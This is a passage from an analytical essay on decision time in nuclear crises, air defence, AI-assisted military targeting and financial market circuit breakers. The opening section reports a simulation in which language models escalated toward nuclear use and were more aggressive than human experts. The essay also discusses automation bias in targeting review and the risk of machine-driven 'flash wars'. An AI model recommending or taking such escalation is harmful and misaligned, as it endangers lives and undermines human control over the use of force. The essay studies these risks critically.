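The deadline may not have caused the change. Payne's deadline scenarios also included fear of a nuclear first strike and a threat to the regime's survival, which could push a model to escalate even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the stakes, although he thinks the deadline is the more likely cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would help separate their effects.

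The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain won the game. Models may have escalated because of these incentives, which real leaders do not share. No humans played the game for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, so the tendency isn't limited to his game. Newer versions have since replaced all three of his models, as he expected.

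Payne's simulation, with twenty-one games between three models, cannot prove that AI systems in general ignore the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945. Payne treats one of the three, GPT-5.2, as a partial exception because it tried to limit its strikes to military targets. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) nevertheless claims that the simulation "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo". The essay also argues that officers are losing the time they need to check a warning. That may be true, but the simulation had no human players, so it provides no evidence about how officers use their time.

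### How much the studies say about time pressure

Only some of the studies varied a time limit, and in each of those something else changed with it.

| Study | Who decided | Time limit | What changed along with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea experiment | 113 volunteers | 1 minute 45 seconds for everyone | Nothing, because the limit was constant |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | 10 or 7 seconds | The images became harder to read |
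| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | 10 or 7 seconds | The images became harder to read |
| Payne | Three language models | A fixed final turn or none | The scenario and its stakes |

In the 9,000-person survey, participants switched answers about 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, whether the advice came from a human or an AI. The shorter time limit may have contributed, but so may the obscured images or the order of the rounds, since the harder ones always came last. Horowitz and Kahn did not aim to test time pressure because they considered its effects well established in earlier research. Time pressure may well worsen judgment, but their survey doesn't measure how much worse people judge a crisis when they have half as much time.

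Payne's deadlines fixed the turn on which the game would end, not how long a model could spend on a decision. A player who is losing as the final turn approaches has little left to lose by gambling. A government facing an ultimatum is in a similar position, even if it has days to think. A president with seven minutes to decide has a different problem, because there may be too little time even to understand the situation.

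A direct test would give people the same crisis and the same 25 indicators, with either 2 minutes or 20 to decide. It would also randomly assign them AI advice, human advice or none. People given 2 minutes might follow the AI because they cannot read all the indicators, or they might ignore it and stay with their first impression.

Machines can also shorten a crisis by acting before people have decided what to do. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the US research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. This is risky because a commander who hands more decisions to machines has fewer chances to stop them. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than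 people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

Analysts call the extreme version of this a "flash war", and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists it among the feared effects of military AI. RAND's wargame makes the mechanism more believable, but a single exploratory game cannot show how often it would happen or what speed would be dangerous.

Nazir and Imtiaz discuss "default-to-delay", a proposed response to machine speed in which nuclear command systems would automatically slow down when they receive anomalous data, instead of speeding up the alert. This could work where a government sets its own pace, for example by deciding how quickly its drones may return fire. It works less well when missiles may already be in flight, because every minute of delay leaves the president less time to decide.

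### From volunteers to leaders with staff

Most participants in these experiments knew little about the decision they faced, and they faced no consequences for mistakes. In the North Korea experiment, 68% reported no significant relevant expertise. Real leaders would probably try harder, and there is some evidence that they are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under far more stress. Leaders might have seen an AI system perform well for years, not just in four practice crises, and the system might draw on thousands of indicators that nobody could read. So the real effect could be smaller or larger than the experiment's 31%.

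The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, which shows how much the choice of participants matters. Horowitz and Kahn had defended their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that their judgement should not differ from the public's. The later West Point study, which they co-wrote, suggests that it does. That does not mean generals and presidents would do better still, because a president cannot check a 67% chance of attack the way a cadet can compare an aircraft's tail with a picture.

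Leaders also have staff, whereas the volunteers and cadets decided alone. An adviser might notice that the indicators look harmless and say so, but this safeguard depends on somebody reading them. If the staff used the same AI to write the briefing, several people would appear to agree when they were all repeating one assessment. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation could also cause over-reliance through procedures that instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Well-trained individuals would then make the same error by following orders. The researchers suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

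The games between language models resemble real government decisions even less. Payne says that nobody proposes to let such models make nuclear decisions, and his results matter mainly because governments might use the models for analysis and advice. The danger would then arise only if a model recommended escalation and an experienced official accepted the recommendation. The North Korea experiment tested whether people accept advice, but the advice was invented and most of the volunteers were inexperienced. Payne tested what models choose when no human can overrule them. An exercise that gave a real model's advice to officials and their usual staff, with different time limits, would provide much better evidence than either study.

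## Military targeting and air defence: authority delegated in advance

Presidents keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, but a junior officer may decide whether to shoot at an incoming conventional missile, and some weapons can fire without human approval. Air defence decisions are delegated because there is so little time to make them. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one type of Iraqi missile reached its target in 3 to 4 minutes and another in 6 to 7, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). If a battery's crew had to ask a minister for permission to fire, the missile would probably hit before they got an answer.

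The US Army's main defence against these missiles was the Patriot system. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, describes its firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace, where it can more easily mistake one object for another, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because shooting down a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to direct each one.

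### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen in the jet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

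The crew checked by sending the encrypted electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's transponder without alerting the aircrew. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The investigators call this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was poorly connected, not that the machine fired by itself.

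US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The British investigators put more weight on the software and training the Army had given the crew. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was known to have. The Army had also trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited longer to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

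Commanders then put launchers on standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody had taken a second look. This precaution failed on 2 April, when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

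*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the invasion, of which nine were successful and two hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel. Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to cause a shootdown. Nuclear warning has the same problem because real attacks are rare, but its officers had a few minutes to consult a second kind of sensor.

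The MIT slides defend firing under uncertainty on the grounds that a missile that gets through could kill thousands, whereas shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If the figures are 1,000 and 10 and the interceptor always works, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about 1%. That supports firing quickly at suspected ballistic missiles, especially if they might carry chemical weapons. The argument is much weaker in the Tornado case, because an anti-radiation missile mainly threatens the battery. If ten lives were at risk either way, firing would have saved lives on average only if the target was more likely than not to be a missile.

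### Rules of engagement and policy on autonomous weapons

*Rules of engagement* are orders, usually authorised in advance by senior officers and lawyers, that state when forces may fire and at what targets. In the Tornado case, the conditions for firing were the software's classification and the missing reply. The crew that fired followed the procedure, but those conditions were too easy to meet.

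Several of the recommendations would make the trigger more reliable without needing more time. The RAF's reviewing commander wanted a check of every aircraft's transponder after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the transponder could fail. The Defense Science Board called for better identification equipment, better data links between units and protected corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions, which might well slow the response.

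After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force went further and withdrew Patriot batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a battery to get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles for them to intercept. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

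Hawley doubts that a human supervisor offers much protection unless the Army invests heavily in training. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of the shootdowns, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert that long. Hawley says the Army could meet its requirement for human control just by having somebody sit at the console. But he thinks near-autonomous operation is necessary against a large salvo of missiles, because operators who insisted on approving each shot would be overwhelmed.

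*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) names Defense Department Directive 3000.09 as the primary US policy on autonomous weapons. The version issued in January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The main debate therefore takes place when officials approve a weapon, and rules of engagement can then restrict its use in a particular operation.

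A contract dispute in 2026 showed that a supplier may want tighter limits than the government does. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Pentagon wanted the right to "any lawful use" of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

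### How software turns data into targets

In air defence, the enemy's missile determines when defenders must act, whereas AI-assisted targeting mostly serves the attacker. The best-documented example of such targeting is the Maven Smart System, a US platform built mainly by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts sort through drone video.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
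|---|---|---|
| Combine data | Puts satellite, drone, radar and other data on one map | Decide where to look |
| Nominate targets | Marks possible targets in images | Confirm or reject each label |
| Filter and rank | Sorts targets by type and importance | Judge whether an attack is lawful and worthwhile |
| Choose a weapon | Ranks available units by distance, time and fuel | Select one |
| Approve | Passes the request up the chain of command | Allow or refuse the strike |
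| Assess | Reviews damage reports and suggests new targets | Judge whether to strike again |

Most of the time saved seems to come from combining the data. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Choosing a weapon is also quicker, because officers no longer copy information between eight or nine systems. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. If both statements are right, the speed of an attack will depend mainly on how long human approval takes.

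Probasco reports that in exercises about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, a commander working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and 20 soldiers sharing the work equally would have 72 seconds each. The comparison with 2003 measures efficiency, not how often the targets were correct. It comes from a study of how the military developed the system, based largely on interviews with people involved. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

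CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, since checking a label is quick. That may be true of a label such as "truck", but it is harder to check whether the truck belongs to a militia, and the image may not show this. *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (GZERO Media, 2026) relays the journalist Katrina Manson's account of an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is an anecdote about one soldier, but the behaviour resembles the automation bias in the experiments with volunteers.

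### Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). They hit more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). That averages about 340 a day.

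AI's contribution to this pace is much less certain. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper said the campaign was nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold increase in strikes. The tenfold figure is probably a better description of how many targets staff can process than of how many they can hit. GZERO Media reports that language models raised Maven's capacity from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. CSIS attributes the fivefold gain to an anonymous official in Manson's book, so the two reports may not be independent. If the gain is real, something other than target processing must have limited the campaign, because US forces struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day.

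The first day is also a poor test of how fast the software finds targets, because an attacker who picks the date can prepare the list beforehand. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and one person two weeks for the Iran war, according to an opinion piece in Rudaw. He was promoting his company's product, but if he's right, AI saved an enormous amount of labour before the war. His claim is weaker evidence of how quickly anyone could find a new target once the war had begun. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

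On the first day, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that intelligence maps still showed the school as part of a military base, and that it had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that the error was probably human and unlikely to have come from new technology. Both explanations can be true, because software can pass on an outdated record without making a new mistake, and a hurried reviewer is less likely to notice the error.

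Whether Maven makes strikes more accurate is also disputed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. It also describes a helicopter strike near a 2019 US raid in Syria, on a vehicle that Maven had detected and human observers had missed. The strike killed two of the men inside and maimed a third, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi reports that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, but this doesn't establish that the software caused the increase, because the military keeps secret which strikes used it.

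### Gaza and the pressure to approve

The most detailed allegations about rushed approval concern Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) relies on investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which reported that automation had raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One unnamed source said he spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. Another said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%.

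The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed this in April 2024, denying that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack is lawful. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of how long the reviews took and how many targets the analysts rejected. If the sources are right, though, the reviews offered almost no protection, because a reviewer who checks only whether a target is male can't tell a militant from a civilian man with the same name.

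Amoroso and colleagues conclude that Israel broke its legal duty to take precautions in attack. That conclusion depends on the magazines' accounts being accurate, but the paper's distinction between two kinds of time pressure is useful either way. Time is "inherently" scarce when an incoming missile sets the deadline, and scarcity is "induced" when superiors press people to keep up with a machine.

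| Example | Time for the decision | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi ballistic missiles, 2003 | A few minutes at most | Imposed by the missile's flight |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Imposed by a threat that didn't exist, and shortened by training to fire early |
| Lavender reviews in Gaza | About 20 seconds, according to a source; disputed by the IDF | Chosen, if the account is accurate |
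| Iran strikes, 2026 | Unknown | Mostly chosen, but imposed for targets about to move or fire |

The White House count for Iran included 1,450 targets in the country's industrial base. A factory stays in place, so an officer could usually take another hour to check the map, whereas a mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away within minutes. Commanders have reasons to hurry even when a target is stationary, since hitting air defences early protects pilots and constant strikes keep the enemy from recovering. But neither reason sets a deadline, so commanders can weigh the benefits of speed against the risk of error. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval alone might not ensure control. Giving reviewers a minimum time per stationary target would address part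 of that concern, but it would slow the campaign.

### Less time for leaders, and the risk of a "flash war"

A fast campaign also gives the governments on both sides less time to respond. US forces fired roughly 900 missiles at Iran in the first 12 hours, an average of one every 48 seconds, and the initial strikes reportedly killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, according to India TV's *How US military used AI to attack Iran and hit 1,000 targets* (2026). If the surviving officials had needed six hours to work out who was in charge and send an offer through a neutral country, US forces would have fired about 450 more missiles at that pace before the offer arrived. If leaders in Washington had wanted to pause after learning of the school in Minab, hundreds more strikes might have gone ahead while they verified the report.

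However, speed took the decision away from political leaders for only part of the war. The campaign lasted at least 38 days, and after three weeks it had slowed to between 300 and 500 targets a day. Leaders can also write pauses into a plan before they approve it. Finding time for diplomacy is harder if both sides have machines that return fire.

That is the situation behind the "flash war" argument in Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). He borrows the idea from the stock market crash of 2010, in which automated trading helped drive prices down within minutes. Suppose two rival countries deploy weapons that can respond to an attack without human approval. Each country can test its own software, but neither can test how the two systems will interact, because both keep their software secret. One system then misreads a manoeuvre and fires. The other returns fire as designed, which appears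 to confirm the first system's mistake, and the fighting spreads before anyone understands how it began. No outside authority can halt a war between two countries the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

Events in Iraq in 2003 give the argument some support. Besides the two shootdowns, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Forces on the same side attacked one another even though they had access to each other's codes and flight plans. The damage stayed limited partly because these forces, unlike enemies, shared commanders who could change the rules for everyone.

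But there are good reasons to doubt that a whole war could start this way. Both sides would have to delegate the decision to fire, and Maven, though fast, still sends a request to a human commander. Unlike electronic trades, missiles and drones take time to arrive and eventually run out, so a local exchange might end before it spread, and leaders could then treat it as an accident. Automated defences might also calm a crisis, because a government that has just intercepted an attack has less reason to retaliate at once. Nobody has documented a flash war between states, only unintended escalation in RAND's wargame.

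These objections are strongest where forces are far apart and people approve each attack. They are weaker for drones or ships at close range with standing permission to return fire, and for cyberattacks, which have no flight time. Human approval also helps less if the person approving has 20 seconds to decide and expects the machine to be right.

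## Financial markets: automatic trading halts since 2010

Many stock exchanges have *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move past a set level, so no official has to decide on the day whether to stop trading. Circuit breakers have worked best when the trading itself was causing the harm, and have helped much less when investors had good reason to sell. In China in 2016, they probably made the selling worse.

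### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that gains or loses value with the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so the sale would protect the company if the shares it held fell further. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), a joint report by the US futures and securities regulators, explains that the company used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program sold the 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, when the company's staff did part of the selling by hand, the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

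High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the contracts at first. They then sold them on, often to one another. This raised the trading volume without adding lasting buyers, and the program sold faster because its pace depended on volume. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program would go from selling 1,800 a minute to 3,600, even if nobody new wanted to own them.

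| Time (p.m., New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had built up, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day; the futures exchange pauses trading |
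| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices soon start to recover |
| 2:47:54 | A share in the consulting firm Accenture sells for one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23, according to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010). The trading pause came less than five minutes after the steepest fall began, so regulators had no time to discuss what to do.

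The five-second pause came from Stop Logic, a safeguard the exchange had designed to prevent cascades of sales. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if a price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. The pause interrupted that chain and gave traders' programs time to send new buy orders. The CFTC and SEC report that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five seconds. Given the timing, the pause is a likely reason for the recovery, but nobody can know whether prices would have recovered without it, since they had already fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters.

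The pause covered only the futures. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds went through at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The New York Stock Exchange had a rule for slowing trading in a falling share, but orders moved to other exchanges that weren't bound by it and had fewer buyers. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, points out that Accenture was still falling while the E-mini was rising. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

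### What caused the crash

CME Group (2010) disputes the importance of the large order, which made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it ran. The 9% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selling company had set its program to keep its share near 9% however many contracts it sold. Much of the remaining volume also came from traders who bought and sold the same contracts within seconds, while the company only sold. But CME Group is right that the market was already under strain, and similar orders on calmer days had caused no crash.

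Kirilenko and colleagues, who had access to records of individual trades, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When such a trader's program detects that a price is about to fall, it sells to the last few buyers at the current price and then offers to trade at the next price down. On a calm day this makes the price fall a few milliseconds sooner. It also costs slower traders money, so they keep fewer contracts on hand and can absorb less when a large seller arrives. Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure that cost directly because the CFTC had ended academic access to the data.

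Other analysts blamed movements in the yen, a hedge fund's purchase of insurance against a market fall, or traders who flooded exchanges with messages to slow down their competitors. In 2015 US authorities added another explanation when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His orders may have helped push prices down, but they don't explain why the remaining buyers disappeared so quickly.

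### Limits on single shares and on the whole market

The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but they did not halt trading during that year's flash crash. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (SEC, 2022), an order that made the current rules permanent, describes how regulators repeatedly adjusted the thresholds.

| Rule adopted | Fall that halted trading | What happened |
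|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 or 400 points on the Dow Jones index, then about 12% and 19% | By 1996 share prices had risen so much that the same points meant 4.5% and 7% |
| 1997 | 350 or 550 points | Both halts came on 27 October 1997, after falls of about 4.5% and 7% |
| 1998 | 10, 20 or 30% | No halt on 6 May 2010 |
| 2012 | 7, 13 or 20% on the S&P 500 | Four halts in March 2020 |

The SEC says that the 2010 crash, a fall of about 9%, did not reach the 10% threshold for a trading halt. A slightly deeper fall would not have triggered a halt either, because the 10% rule applied only before 2:30 p.m. and the selling program started at 2:32.

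Under the 2012 rules, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if, before 3:25 p.m., the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. A 9% fall on an afternoon like that of 6 May 2010 would now stop trading for 15 minutes.

A second set of rules limits each stock's price separately. Large companies' shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, and the limit for most others is 10%, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, they can trade only between $95 and $105. If trading gets stuck at either limit, it pauses for five minutes. These limits apply on every exchange, so a seller can no longer avoid them by sending the order elsewhere, as happened with Accenture.

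### August 2015: too many separate pauses

The new limits had their first hard test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy sent share prices down sharply at the opening. The S&P 500 did not fall far enough to trigger a market-wide halt, but trading in individual securities was paused 1,278 times. Of those pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, or about three each. InvestmentNews's *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* takes these figures from a research note by SEC staff.

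Most exchange-traded products are funds that own a basket of shares and whose shares trade on an exchange. If the fund becomes cheaper than the basket, traders can buy the fund and sell the basket, which pulls the two prices together. That morning, nearly half of the shares the funds held had not begun trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Traders couldn't tell what the baskets were worth, so they stopped buying the funds, and the funds' prices fell until they hit their limits.

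The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the SEC blamed both the opening procedures and the trading rules for making the swings worse. That can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly although all Nasdaq shares had opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause. Still, the morning showed a weakness in halting securities one at a time, since a pause in one can remove the information people need to price another.

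### March 2020: four market-wide halts

The S&P 500 first fell far enough to trigger the 2012 market-wide rules during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by US exchanges with advisers from large trading firms, gives the timing of each halt to the second.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
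| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The 2020 halts worked as a procedure. On each day, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index reached 7%, so everyone was ready. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time. The weakest step was manual. CME Group's staff halted the futures by hand after hearing the announcement on the call, which took about a minute, and about 4,400 contracts traded in that time. The delay mattered little in 2020, but a minute would have covered much of the worst of the 2010 crash.

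It is unclear whether the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group concludes that they did, because prices fluctuated less afterwards, but the SEC found this evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little earlier trading for comparison, and prices normally become steadier as the morning goes on. The SEC agreed that the halts had caused no apparent harm.

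Other research is similarly mixed. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, reports that selling pressure eased after trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices were more volatile just after reopening and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but also that investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares. A useful pause might look roughly like this, since it gives buyers time to find bargains even if the first few minutes of trading are volatile.

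On all four days the index fell further after the halt, because a 15-minute pause could not change what investors feared. On Sunday 15 March the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut interest rates almost to zero, and the next morning the market fell 7% within two seconds of opening. On 17 March the Federal Reserve announced emergency lending and the White House backed direct payments to households. The S&P 500 rose 6% that day but fell far enough the next day to trigger another halt.

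### China in 2016, and the rush to sell before a halt

China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days in January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day, and again on 7 January. On the 7th, it reached the 7% threshold within a few minutes of trading reopening, so the market was open for less than 15 minutes. That evening the securities regulator suspended the circuit breaker, saying it had not been the main cause of the falls but had done more harm than good.

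The regulator blamed what economists call the *magnet effect*, in which investors sell faster because a halt is near. Consider an investor who can sell now or wait. If the market closes first, she expects to lose a further 5% overnight, and if it stays open, she expects to gain 2% from a recovery. With *q* as the chance of a closure, she should sell now if:

5*q* > 2(1 − *q*)

This holds whenever *q* is above 2/7, or about 29%. As the index approaches the threshold, *q* rises and more investors sell, which raises *q* further. Without a threshold, an investor could wait, since she could still sell later in the day.

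The Chinese rule strengthened this incentive because only two percentage points separated the short halt from the closure, so investors spent the 15 minutes preparing to sell before the market shut. In the United States, the second halt comes six points after the first and lasts only 15 minutes, and a full closure requires a fall of 20%. Moves of 5% were also much more common in China, where small investors did most of the trading.

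The circuit breaker's effect is hard to separate from other influences on share prices, though. China's currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. Shares rose on the first day without the circuit breaker, but by then the regulator had also set new limits on those shareholders' sales.

In 2016 an advisory subcommittee cited the Chinese evidence when it suggested raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%, according to the SEC. It is unclear from the US data for 2020 whether an approaching halt speeds up selling. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold, but on 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07% and then rebounded before reaching 7%. Trading halted on four of the five days that month when the index fell by at least 6%, but frightened investors might have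 sold just as heavily without the prospect of a halt.

### Silicon Valley Bank: a run that a pause could not stop

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise new capital. Its customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, who knew one another and quickly spread the news. On Thursday they withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of the bank's deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, but California's regulator closed it that morning. The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, compares these withdrawals with those at Washington Mutual, where customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days in 2008.

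A 15-minute halt to withdrawals would only have given depositors more reason to leave. In a share market, the price falls until somebody wants to buy, but a bank deposit has no such price. Customers who withdraw early get all their money, while those who wait may get less, so each has a reason to go first. A pause also would not have reversed the bank's losses on its bonds. A longer halt would have prevented companies from paying their staff, and customers of similar banks might have feared that their own bank would be next.

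The run stopped because the government promised to pay depositors in full. Most of the deposits were above the $250,000 limit on federal insurance. To cover them, the boards of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation each had to approve an exception by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury secretary had to agree after consulting the president. They announced the guarantee on Sunday evening, 12 March. The Federal Reserve also offered to lend to other banks against the face value of their bonds, so that they wouldn't have to sell them at a loss.

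Officials got the pause they needed only because the run happened to begin shortly before a weekend. If it had begun on a Monday morning, it could have emptied the bank by Tuesday night, with three working days left before the next weekend.

Depositors' withdrawals on Thursday left little time to respond, but the bank and its supervisors had already let months pass without fixing its problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. It was also poorly prepared to borrow from the Federal Reserve, because it had pledged too few bonds in advance and couldn't quickly transfer others to use as collateral.

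### Could AI shorten a crisis from days to minutes?

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue in VoxEU's *AI financial crises* that stress which once took days or weeks to unfold could now take minutes or hours. In their account, every bank must decide after a shock whether to stay in the market or run. Running gives up profits needlessly if enough other banks stay, but staying could bankrupt the bank if the others run. People take time to call meetings and find out what other banks are doing, which gives the central bank a chance to step in. AI could analyse the situation and act much sooner, leaving the central bank less time.

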